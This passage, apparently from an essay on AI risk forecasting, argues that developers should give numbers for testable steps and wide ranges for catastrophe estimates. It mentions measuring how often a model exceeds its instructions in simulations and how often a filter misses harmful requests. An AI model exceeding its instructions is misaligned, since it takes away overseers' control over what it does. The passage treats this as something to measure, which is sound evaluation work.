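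Yet the experts' mistake came to light only because they had given a date. Nobody could have shown them to be wrong if they had written that such a model was "some way off". This suggests using numbers mainly for the testable steps of an argument, such as how often a filter misses a harmful request, how often a model exceeds its instructions in a simulation, or how likely the next model is to cross a threshold. Readers could then use a developer's record to judge how far to trust its estimates. For the final judgement about a catastrophe, it is more honest to give a wide range, with reasons for both ends, than a single figure, and a range is easier to challenge than the word "low".
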